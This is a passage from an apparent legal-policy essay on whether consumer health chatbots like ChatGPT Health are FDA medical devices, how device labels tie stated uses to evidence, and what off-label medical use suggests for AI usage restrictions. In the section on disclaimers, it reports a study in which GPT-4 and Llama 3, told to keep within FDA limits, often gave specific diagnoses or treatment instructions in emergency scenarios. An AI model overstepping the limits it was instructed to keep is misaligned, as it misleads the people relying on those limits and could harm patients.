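But falling outside the proviso does not make a product a device. Under the regulation, knowing about a use *may* show intent, so a court could still find the evidence too weak. The FDA also deleted the old duty for every manufacturer, including those the proviso doesn't protect. And if knowledge were always enough, even search engines and medical encyclopaedias would be devices, because their publishers know that people use them to diagnose themselves.

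The contrary reading is more convincing when a developer does nothing to promote its general chatbot for health. The company's knowledge of a health use should count for more once it acts on that knowledge by building a health product around the use.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 for a small group of early users. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and is meant to support medical care, not replace it. The same post invites users to connect their medical records and suggests asking about cholesterol trends, recent test results and what to raise with a doctor. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions* quotes fine print that extends the disclaimer to "any health condition."

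OpenAI's other expressions are less clear-cut. According to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*, the launch marketing showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. Asking how to relieve a symptom is asking for treatment in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the answer is only to rest and drink water.

The design evidence is stronger. More than 260 physicians gave OpenAI feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times, which shaped, among other things, how urgently the model encourages people to follow up with a clinician. OpenAI also tests the underlying model with HealthBench, a set of health conversations that it scores with physician-written criteria. These efforts matter for intended use, regardless of how accurate the product is in practice, because they show that OpenAI deliberately built it to give good answers about an individual's health,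 including whether the person needs care soon.

As for the circumstances, OpenAI reported at launch that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The figure had passed 300 million by the time OpenAI opened the feature to all adult users in the United States on 23 July. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that over 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with permission. This makes the product more convenient, but it is now harder to argue that the medical information stays within a narrow, carefully described tool.

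In its July announcement, OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace the judgement of medical professionals, but leaves out the sentence about diagnosis and treatment. Its executives still repeated that disclaimer at a press briefing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

### The argument that it is a device

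In the Petrie-Flom Center article, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that OpenAI's disclaimer does not take ChatGPT Health outside the definition of a medical device. They say people will predictably use it to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish. If OpenAI has not built guardrails to prevent that use, they consider the omission a feature of the product's design. They add that the FDA can regulate a product with many functions even if only one has a medical purpose.

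Martin and Peile's point about guardrails is the weakest part of their case. In the FDA's design examples, such as the wrongly sized stent, the seller has shaped the product to suit the undeclared use. Failing to prevent a use is different, since a kitchen knife doesn't become a surgical device just because nothing stops someone from operating with it. Their case would be stronger if it relied on what OpenAI added, such as the connection to medical records and the training on when to send people to a doctor.

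The opposing view is that a seller's stated use should largely decide a product's intended use unless there is good reason to think the statement false. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington described the FDA as recognising that "there may be situations" in which it looks beyond the manufacturer's statements, which suggests that it usually starts with them. Shapiro points to a similar preference in the statute, which requires the FDA to judge intended use from the proposed labeling when it reviews certain devices before sale. If the design suggests a harmful off-label use, the agency can require a warning but cannot make the manufacturer seek clearance for that use. This rule protects companies that submit a device for review, so it would not directly help OpenAI, but it shows that Congress was wary of letting regulators infer new uses from design.

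There is also a practical argument for accepting OpenAI's disclaimer. Preparing questions for an appointment is a real use that many people want. A rule that ignored the disclaimer because some users go further would make it difficult to offer a product for that use without also proving that it works for the uses the disclaimer excludes.

The evidence against the disclaimer is considerable but not overwhelming. A regulator could reasonably find that OpenAI intends ChatGPT Health to help people judge what their symptoms and test results mean. Whether that counts as diagnosis depends on how one distinguishes explaining medical information from making a recommendation.

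Anthropic's health product raises much the same problem. Days after OpenAI's launch, Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare. It is aimed largely at hospitals and insurers, but it also lets paying US subscribers connect their health records. Anthropic suggested asking Claude to summarise a medical history or explain test results, and said Claude would direct people to professionals for personal guidance. Its usage policy goes further than OpenAI's disclaimer by requiring qualified review in medical treatment, but Anthropic knows that a subscriber asking about their own blood test at home has no reviewer. The work for insurers is easier to classify because Congress has excluded software for administrative tasks, such as billing, from the device definition.

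### Where the FDA drew the line in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI's launch, the FDA updated two guidance documents on software and health products. Guidance does not bind the agency or companies, but it indicates which products the FDA intends to pursue. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* argues that the updates add flexibility in places without rewriting the earlier policies, though some commentators saw them as major deregulation.

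The first document covers general wellness products, which must be intended only for general wellness and present a low risk to safety, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). The update expressly added wearables that monitor the body. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the law excludes software from the device definition if it encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. If the software links healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases, the FDA instead chooses not to enforce the device rules, a practice called enforcement discretion.

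A company cannot get this treatment just by calling its product a "wellness" product. An article in the National Law Review advises manufacturers to review their advertising, dashboards, notifications and support pages together, because any of them can suggest a medical purpose. It also warns against encouraging users to rely on a product for medical decisions.

The second document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, covers software that helps with decisions about patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes such software from the device definition if it meets four criteria:

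1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment that monitors the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

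The examples in the table come from the two policies and show how small changes to a product can alter its status.

| What the software does | The FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Encourages exercise without reference to disease | Not a device |
| Links healthy habits to a lower risk of certain chronic diseases | Enforcement discretion, if low risk |
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an abnormal heart rhythm | Not a device, if it meets all four criteria |
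| Predicts a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk for a doctor, as a single score | Enforcement discretion |
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device, and a focus of oversight |
| Calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose for the patient | Device |

The 24-hour prediction fails the fourth criterion because a doctor may not have time to check the reasoning. Software that uses a language model can meet this criterion. At FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that such software may qualify if it gives professionals enough information to review its recommendations independently.

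Consumer chatbots fail the third criterion because the FDA states that software functions that make recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device." A chatbot that looks at a photo of a rash may also fail the first criterion, since the FDA counts an ordinary picture as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose.

Two other FDA policies soften the apparent consequences for ChatGPT Health. The agency's policy on mobile apps treats patient education as outside the device definition, even when the software selects information to suit the patient. The agency also says its existing non-enforcement policies still apply to software for patients. OpenAI could therefore argue that its product educates people, and that the FDA should not enforce device rules against it if it occasionally does more.

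The argument works well for some questions and badly for others. Explaining what a cholesterol test measures is education, but telling someone whether to stop taking a statin is a recommendation. A conventional app might offer only education, while a chatbot's users can ask for both in the same conversation. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT told him his dizziness was "not something dangerous" and that he would need eight to ten more episodes before it warranted serious concern. He delayed treatment for about six weeks and nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block* (2026). OpenAI disputes his account of its responsibility and says ChatGPT "is not a doctor." He was using an older model, before ChatGPT Health existed, but advice like that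 would be hard to describe as education.

The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) describes as covering the technology's "unique risks" and potential promise for patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. But the Chamber asks the FDA not to use "device" for software that falls outside the statutory definition. A risk scale would help the FDA decide how much evidence to require for a device, but the agency would still need the intended-use test to decide which chatbots are devices.

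### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots stay within the limits that a disclaimer implies. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device, told them to comply, and asked them about preventive care and medical emergencies. The models largely complied on preventive care, but in emergencies they often gave specific diagnoses or treatment instructions of the kind the FDA regulates. The models are old now, and the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves. The FDA has since relaxed its position on single recommendations to doctors, although emergencies still fail the fourth criterion. The study suggests that an instruction to a model may not keep its output outside the device definition, but it gives no direct evidence of what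 the developers intended.

Disclaimers have also become rarer in models' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave medical questions and images to successive generations of models released between 2022 and 2025, and found a sharp fall in the share of answers warning that the model was not a substitute for professional advice. Developers may have had a good reason, since people stop reading a warning that appears on every answer. But this leaves the disclaimer in launch posts and terms of service, where a worried person in the middle of a conversation is unlikely to see it. A regulator asking what a reasonable person would conclude about the product should give such a disclaimer less weight.

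A disclaimer is most useful to a seller when it matches everything else about the product. If a company says its chatbot is for appointment preparation, advertises it for that and trains it to decline requests for a diagnosis, the statement is good evidence of intended use. When a manufacturer has disabled a software function in a device, the FDA might not review that function until the manufacturer wants to unlock it. By contrast, a developer that relies on a usage restriction leaves the function unlocked and asks the customer not to use it.

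The FDA said in 2021 that it would not treat a firm's safety warnings to health care providers about an unapproved use as evidence that the firm intends that use. That statement concerned products already on the medical market, but the same reasoning applies to an AI developer that tells people how its model fails at diagnosis, since the warning alone does not show that the developer intends the model to be used that way.

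A disclaimer cannot cancel contrary evidence from the seller's marketing, design and dealings with customers. The FDA asks whether a company means what it says about a product's purpose. Neither a disclaimer nor a bare usage restriction shows that the product is unreliable for the use it rules out.

This makes the test difficult to borrow for AI usage restrictions. In device law, a seller disclaims a use to avoid rules that would require evidence, so regulators have reason to be suspicious of the disclaimer. Under the weak version of the labeling proposal, by contrast, a developer that restricts a use because the model is unreliable would take on a duty to disclose evidence. Developers would then have a reason to leave restrictions out, and regulators would have to examine how developers sell and design their models even when the usage policy contains no relevant restriction.

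## How device law ties a stated use to evidence

Once a product's intended use makes it a medical device, that use also largely determines how much evidence its maker must produce. The maker of the home blood pressure cuff would begin by finding the category the cuff belongs to. The FDA has several thousand categories, which it defines mainly by intended use and by indications, the conditions or patient groups a device is meant for. Each category has a risk class:

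- **Class I** covers low-risk devices such as tongue depressors. They are subject to general controls, which include rules on manufacturing and labeling.
- **Class II** covers moderate-risk devices, including automatic blood pressure cuffs. The FDA can add special controls for a category, such as particular tests or warnings.
- **Class III** covers the highest-risk devices, such as pacemakers, which generally need premarket approval.

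### The three main routes to market

Most Class II devices, including cuffs, reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device has the same intended use as a predicate, a device already legally on sale. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA may request only the data it needs for that comparison. For the cuff, evidence of accurate readings would be enough, and the maker would not have to show that people who own it have fewer strokes.

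De Novo classification is for new kinds of low-to-moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The maker has to show that the device is safe and effective without comparing it to one, and the FDA writes special controls that also apply to later devices of the same kind. IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, took this route in 2018. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. The label's narrow claim therefore came with error rates measured in the kind of clinic that would use the software.

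Premarket approval, the most demanding route, requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use, normally with data from clinical trials.

AI devices rarely take the more demanding routes. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised came through 510(k) clearance, and only 16 were in Class III. So for most medical AI, the strength of the link between a stated use and evidence depends on how demanding the comparison with a predicate device is.

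### Misbranding and directions for use

The FDA enforces that link partly through misbranding law, which makes it illegal to sell a device with defective labeling. A device is misbranded if its labeling is "false or misleading in any particular" (Gerke, 2023, *“Nutrition Facts Labels” for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*). Labeling can mislead by omitting relevant facts as well as by stating false ones. The FDA can respond with warning letters, recalls or court injunctions, and severe cases can lead to criminal penalties.

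A device is also misbranded if its labeling lacks adequate directions for use, meaning directions that let a layperson use it safely for its intended purposes. This makes it hard for a seller to promote a use it has no evidence for. If the cuff's maker starts selling it for newborns, the adult directions no longer cover every intended purpose. The maker can't fix this by printing new directions, because selling the cuff for newborns without a new clearance is also misbranding.

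Some devices are unsafe without professional supervision, so no directions would be adequate for a layperson. The law exempts these prescription devices from the usual requirement to provide such directions if the maker restricts them to licensed practitioners or their patients and gives practitioners the information they need to use them safely, including indications, hazards and side effects.

Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review high-risk outputs resembles a prescription requirement. But a prescription label must also include warnings for the practitioner about what might go wrong, which Anthropic's usage policy lacks.

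### Four kinds of label statement

Medical labels distinguish several things that a developer's "do not use for X" could mean. The FDA's labeling rule for prescription drugs defines them most clearly, and the agency's 1991 guidance on device labeling is similar. The AI statements in the table are invented.

| Statement | What it means | What the seller needs to support it | Possible AI counterpart |
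|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | The product is for this condition or patient group | Enough evidence for its route to market | "Drafts discharge summaries for a doctor to check" |
| Contraindication | Do not use the product here, because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | A known hazard | "Do not use for children's drug doses. It made dangerous errors in our tests" |
| Warning | The product may cause a serious harm, which users should watch for or avoid | Reasonable evidence of a causal link, but not proof | "May misread handwritten decimal points. Check every figure" |
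| Use not evaluated | There is too little evidence to say whether the product is safe or works here | An honest account of what is missing | "We have tested this only in English" |

The drug rule requires contraindications to be "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities." If nobody has shown that a drug causes allergic reactions, for example, its maker should not list allergy to the drug as a contraindication. This strictness is justified because an unfounded contraindication can deprive patients of a useful treatment and makes doctors take the well-founded ones less seriously. When a drug's maker lacks evidence about children, the label instead states that safety and effectiveness in children have not been established.

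Amodei's statement that AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons is worded like a contraindication. To meet the drug rule's standard for one, Anthropic would have to identify a known hazard. Without published test results, the restriction is closer to a warning or a statement that the use has not been evaluated. Meta's ban on operating heavy machinery also sounds like a contraindication, but Meta identifies no hazard. Meta's Llama 4 model card excludes languages beyond those it lists as supported, which is more like a limited indication.

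Device law requires much less of a maker that merely leaves a use out. The cuff's maker can seek clearance for adults alone without proving that the cuff fails on newborns. It needs evidence to claim a use or to assert that a use is dangerous, but it can decline to claim a use for any reason, including the cost of a study. The weak version of the labeling proposal should therefore borrow from the rules on contraindications and warnings, because the rules on indications offer little help with a developer's decision to exclude a use.

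### UpDoc's insulin software

UpDoc makes software that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. In June 2026, it announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first software device with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. The law firm connects the announcement to a clearance dated 23 December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, cautioned in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that UpDoc might mean a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published. The FDA's published documents on the December clearance describe a "Conversation Service" that patients can talk to or message, but they never mention a language model.

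In December the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc for prescription use only, to manage medication in adults diagnosed with type 2 diabetes by giving them insulin instructions based on a plan specified by their health care provider. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it should not be used in patients with type 1 diabetes.

A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing or speaking. The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's protocol and returns it to the patient.

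UpDoc built limits into the product that tightly restrict what its conversational part can do. It can record whether a patient has a symptom but cannot interpret or diagnose it. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's protocol doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, a single adjustment cannot change the dose by more than 20%. Repeated daily reductions trigger a review by the clinician.

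UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin-dose calculator that patients operate with a keypad. To show equivalence, UpDoc submitted software testing, cybersecurity testing and a study of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. It did no clinical testing for the submission. A randomised trial at Stanford of an earlier voice-based system, which Innolitics identifies as the product's clinical origin, had finished in 2022, but the FDA's summaries do not cite it.

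Innolitics argues that the main risk from the language model is passing the wrong facts to the calculator. If a patient reports a glucose reading of 118 and the software records 180, a correct formula could still produce the wrong dose. The published summaries don't include how often the conversational part records readings correctly or how many people took part in the usability study. The FDA may have seen those figures, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software can't find them in the public record.

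No published test supports UpDoc's exclusion of type 1 diabetes either. The exclusion is reasonable because people with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so an insufficient dose can quickly become dangerous. But this reason comes from general medical knowledge, not from a measured failure of the software. Lawmakers who required AI developers to support their restrictions would have to decide whether such knowledge is enough or whether developers must test their own models.

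The clearance is a good example of a stated use that a regulator can examine, largely because the language model does so little. A clinician sets the rules and fixed software calculates the dose, so the FDA could compare most of the product with an ordinary calculator. OpenAI could not use the same approach for a chatbot that gives open-ended medical advice, because no approved protocol exists for checking each answer.

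### Updates agreed in advance

A device maker normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would be a serious obstacle for software that changes every few weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the remedy Congress authorised in 2022, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker tells the FDA which changes it plans to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new clearance.

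UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change:

1. adjusting default settings and clinical definitions,
2. adding new insulin products,
3. adding dosing options within the logic that the FDA has already cleared,
4. improving the interface, including adding languages,
5. accepting the same data from new sources, such as another glucose monitor.

Every update must pass all its automated tests, and imported readings must exactly match those a patient would have entered by hand. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. UpDoc must tell users about the changes and update the labeling. If it makes a major change outside the plan without a new submission, the device becomes misbranded.

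None of the five categories mentions replacing the language model. UpDoc would have to assess whether such a change needed a new submission, even if the replacement did better on general benchmarks. Deployers that build on another company's foundation model would often face this problem, because the developer may update or retire the model on its own schedule.

Kim doubts that these plans suit machine learning at all. A programmer who fixes a bug usually knows what the fix will do, but retraining can change a model in unexpected ways. Kim cites experiments in which researchers repeatedly retrained BERT, an early language model, with different random starting values in its final layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. The best reply is that a plan can require each new version to pass the same tests before release, so the maker doesn't have to predict what retraining will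 do. But the tests have to be good enough to catch the unexpected changes, since a new language model could score perfectly on unit conversions and still misunderstand patients with strong accents.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

If 510(k) clearance lets weakly tested devices through, we might expect those devices to fail more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for this pattern in 950 AI devices. They used FDA summaries to classify each device as having a prospective trial, a test on existing patient data, or no reported clinical validation, and searched for recalls up to November 2024.

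Sixty devices, about 6%, had a total of 182 recall events. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion reported for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, the researchers found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

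This is consistent with weak evidence leading to faulty products but doesn't prove that it does. A company may have done a study that the public summary leaves out. Publicly traded companies had even higher odds of recall, 5.9 times those of private companies, and Lee and colleagues could only speculate about why. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure, since a maker that quietly fixes a fault in a software update may never appear in the data.

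Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a later study of 903 devices, many of which were presumably also in the earlier study. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But the researchers also accounted for whether the AI was part of a physical machine, which Lee and colleagues had not. Combined devices had more than four times the recall risk of standalone software. After adjustment for this and other factors, devices whose records lacked information about a clinical study had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of those with a study. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a large one.

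Ren and colleagues also found that the most frequently reported problems among recalled devices involved how people used them, affecting 12 of 43 devices. In some cases, users did not use the software as the manufacturer expected. A maker can have sound evidence for the stated use and still have a problem if people use the product differently.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes a broader complaint about whether AI devices improve patients' health. That matters to buyers, but most labels make narrower claims. Software cleared to measure a tumour can measure it accurately without helping anyone live longer. The FDA mainly checks the claim on the label, so the evidence only has to be as broad as that claim.

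### What Gerke would put on the label

Gerke objects that users often cannot see the evidence behind a device. The FDA's labeling regulations contain almost nothing specific to AI. Gerke cites a 2021 survey of 161 AI devices by the news outlet STAT. Only 7 had public information about the race or ethnicity of the people in their data, and only 13 had it about gender. A dermatologist using a skin-cancer tool might therefore not know that its developer had trained it mostly on images of pale skin.

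Gerke proposes that every AI device carry a short, standard label modelled on the nutrition panel on packaged food. It would list eleven types of information, including:

- indications, limitations, warnings and contraindications,
- test results from each clinical site, and whether the studies were prospective,
- the sources and diversity of the data,
- alternatives to the device,
- the date of the latest update.

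In *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices* (2025), Gerke adds a simpler front-of-package label and requirements for labeling AI-generated content.

Gerke answers the objection that nobody reads labels by arguing that people should at least have the choice, and that regulators can test whether a label works. The FDA did this when it asked for evidence that people could use Apple's heart-rhythm app correctly after reading only its labeling. The legal scholar Nicholson Price raises a harder objection. He doubts that labels would do much to prevent off-label use, or to help when a tool moves to a hospital unlike the one where its maker developed it. Gerke largely accepts that labels cannot solve these problems alone, and argues that a label must never excuse selling a badly designed device.

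Gerke's label would be a better model for AI disclosure than most current device labels. A developer that restricted medical advice because of errors could disclose its evidence for the restriction in the same format. Hospitals and other deployers would probably read the disclosure even if patients didn't.

### Kim's case against treating AI as a device

Kim thinks the main mistake is regulating AI as a device at all, which better labels wouldn't fix. Congress wrote the device framework in 1976 for physical objects. Kim compares the FDA's later decision to include software to calling a method of peeling potatoes a kitchen appliance. Kim thinks machine-learning models fit even less well, because their behaviour comes from statistical patterns learned from data rather than from instructions that a reviewer can inspect.

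This matters most when a device is compared with a predicate. Engineers can learn a lot about a catheter from its diameter and material, but two AI models with the same design can behave quite differently, so similar designs are little evidence of safety. Kim traces the predicates of WRDensity, an AI tool for assessing breast density, back through a series of devices to 1991, when none used AI. The FDA's categories can also be broad. AI software that analyses snoring is in the same risk class as software for assessing strokes, and UpDoc's insulin software falls under a regulation for lung-function calculators.

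Kim's alternative is to test AI as regulators test drugs, by observing what it does. Kim cites a review of 86 AI systems for radiology in which 70 performed worse on data from outside their development, a few by more than 20%. Kim considers three reforms:

1. Keep AI within device law, but make each product match its predicate's performance on recent data that its maker did not use for training. The FDA could also refuse clearance because of uses beyond the one the maker proposes.
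2. Regulate medical AI as a drug. Kim acknowledges that the FDA's drug reviewers lack the relevant expertise and that frequent software updates would be awkward.
3. Create a new FDA centre for medical AI, which Kim prefers in the long run.

The FDA explains in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that an AI device can be equivalent to a conventional one with the same intended use, despite the different technology, if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and meets the other requirements. Kim's description of 510(k) clearance as requiring no testing is also too strong, since UpDoc's submission included tests, though no clinical study.

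Device law already allows the kind of testing Kim wants, which is a better reply to Kim. IDx-DR is a device, and its makers measured its errors in real clinics. The FDA could demand similar evidence more often, though it might need Congress to change the 510(k) rules. Kim's evidence is a strong criticism of how the FDA compares AI products with older ones, but a weaker argument that the device category is wrong. It gives no reason to stop tying stated uses to evidence, and drug regulation would tie them more tightly.

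Kim's suggestion that the FDA consider uses beyond the proposed one would be particularly hard to apply to products built on foundation models, because almost any of them could do things its maker had not tested. The FDA would have to refuse most of these products or require makers to disable the extra abilities, as UpDoc did when it limited what its software does with symptoms.

Other critics think the FDA already demands too much. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion article, points out that Harrison.ai's chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorised for only five in the US. Wider availability abroad doesn't prove the software is reliable for all 124. But if reviewing one X-ray tool use by use yields only five authorised findings, a similar review of a foundation model would leave nearly everything it can do outside the label.

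## Off-label use: who may depart from the label

If the FDA reviewed a foundation model one use at a time, most of what people do with it would fall outside its label. In medicine, a use outside the label is not necessarily forbidden, because American doctors may use authorised devices off-label. Lawmakers who want to copy device law for AI have to decide whether to include this freedom and who should have it.

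### What doctors may do and makers may not

In 1997, Congress protected doctors' freedom to use medical devices off-label. The provision, reproduced in OpenJurist's *21 USC 396*, bars any reading of federal device law that would "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's freedom to choose a lawfully sold device for any condition a patient has, as long as they have a legitimate professional relationship. The FDA can still restrict a device's sale, distribution and labeling, and the ban on promoting unapproved uses remains. The section mentions only devices, as the Drug & Device Law Blog points out, but doctors may also prescribe drugs off-label.

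Regulators and doctors have disputed the limits of this provision, which FDLI's *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food* (2022) calls the "practice of medicine exception." The FDA had banned electric shock devices for treating self-injury but left them legal for other purposes. A federal appeals court set the ban aside in 2021 because it interfered with medical practice. Congress responded the next year by letting the FDA ban a device for a particular use.

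The main argument for letting doctors depart from the label is that patients differ from the groups in which makers test their products. FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) explains that off-label use may be most common when no product has proved effective for a disease, or when a patient has already tried every approved product. Dartmouth's announcement of a prescribing study (2006) gives more everyday reasons, such as avoiding an interaction with another drug.

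Labels also lag behind medical knowledge. To add a use, a maker has to gather evidence and go back to the FDA, and it may not bother if the market is small. Use in children is a standard example because makers often test only on adults. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) cites a paediatrics article that describes off-label use of many devices as the most common and appropriate practice in the field.

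Other institutions supervise doctors' off-label use, which the FDA leaves alone. States license doctors, and state medical boards can discipline them. A doctor who departs from a label is expected to know the product's risks and have a sound scientific reason, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice. But this supervision has gaps. Davis quotes a 2021 article that found no appellate ruling requiring doctors to tell patients that a use is off-label.

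Makers have less freedom because they profit from every extra sale. Evidence that a product works for one use doesn't guarantee that it works for another, and the FDA argues that punishing false claims afterwards comes too late for injured patients. The ban on promotion also gives makers a reason to study new uses. If a company could advertise its adult blood pressure cuff for newborns without testing it on them, it would have little to gain from a trial that might go badly.

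### How often doctors depart, and on what evidence

Most research on off-label use concerns drugs. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated from a national survey of US doctors that 21% of uses of 160 common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of those off-label uses had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, a drug for seizures, 83% of uses were off-label.

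More recently, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, classified 25% of about 1.6 million US outpatient prescriptions as off-label. They counted a prescription as on-label if the drug was approved for any condition the patient had. When they considered only the condition linked to the prescription, the off-label share rose to about 44%.

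They also classified 54% of prescriptions as contraindicated, but that figure is doubtful. Their database lists 17 contraindications for omeprazole, a common stomach-acid drug, so it probably uses a much looser standard than the FDA, which accepts only known hazards as contraindications on a drug label.

The best evidence on harm comes from *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016), which followed 46,021 primary care patients in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The clinics' software let doctors record why they prescribed each drug and how the treatment turned out. About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong scientific evidence, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

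Patients had 19.7 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use, compared with 12.5 for on-label use. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that:

- off-label use overall had a 44% higher rate of adverse events (95% confidence interval 30% to 60%),
- off-label use without strong evidence had a 54% higher rate (37% to 72%),
- off-label use with strong evidence had a 10% higher rate, but the interval ran from 12% lower to 38% higher, so there may have been no difference.

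Doctors chose which patients received drugs off-label. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, Dreischulte, a commentator, suggests that these patients may be more vulnerable to begin with, which could be why drug makers left them out of trials. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a small Italian study of 230 children, found adverse reactions with about 13% of prescriptions, whether off-label or on-label. But children who took two or more off-label drugs had much higher odds of a reaction.

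The Canadian results suggest that the evidence behind a use matters more than whether the use is on the label. They also show that licensing and malpractice law don't ensure that doctors have strong evidence when they depart from the label. If lawmakers let qualified professionals override AI usage restrictions, many of the resulting uses might be poorly supported too. Publishing test results for restricted uses would at least give those professionals some evidence to consult.

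### Who would play the doctor's part for AI

Usage policies reverse the medical arrangement. Device law restricts how a seller promotes a device but lets doctors depart from the label. A usage policy restricts the customer instead, and the developer's own promotion is limited mainly by general advertising law. OpenAI's policy forbids customers from selling an unsupervised chatbot that diagnoses other people's rashes, but it doesn't limit what OpenAI may say about using ChatGPT for rashes. A customer who wants to depart from the policy also needs the developer's permission, such as a case-by-case exception from OpenAI, whereas a doctor can use the cuff on a child without asking its maker.

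A consumer who asks a chatbot to diagnose their own rash has no medical training, and no licensing board supervises them. But they bear the risk of a wrong answer themselves, and the law often lets people take that kind of risk. For example, nobody needs a doctor's permission to put an over-the-counter cream on a rash the label doesn't mention. The cream, however, comes with directions and warnings written for a layperson, while an AI usage policy contains no error rates.

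Among businesses, a hospital comes closest to the doctor's role. It employs licensed clinicians, answers for their mistakes and can test a model on its own records. It may come to know more than the developer about how the model performs in its wards, which is a good reason to let it override a restriction based on unreliability. A bank that wants a model to reject loan applicants without review has a weaker case for overriding one. It may understand credit well, but it acts in its own interest, and the applicants harmed by the model's errors didn't choose the model.

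The qualified reviewer whom Anthropic requires for high-risk uses has a narrower job than a doctor who uses a device off-label. The doctor judges the use itself, while the reviewer can reject a particular output but cannot decide that a use is safe enough to go ahead without review.

The Department of War argued that commanders, rather than Anthropic, should decide which lawful uses of Claude were appropriate, a freedom similar to the doctor's. Commanders have relevant training and legal duties. But a doctor acts for a patient, who can usually refuse the treatment, whereas a commander does not act for the people an autonomous weapon might target. The analogy therefore supports the department's claim that commanders are qualified to make these decisions better than its claim that they should be free to make them.

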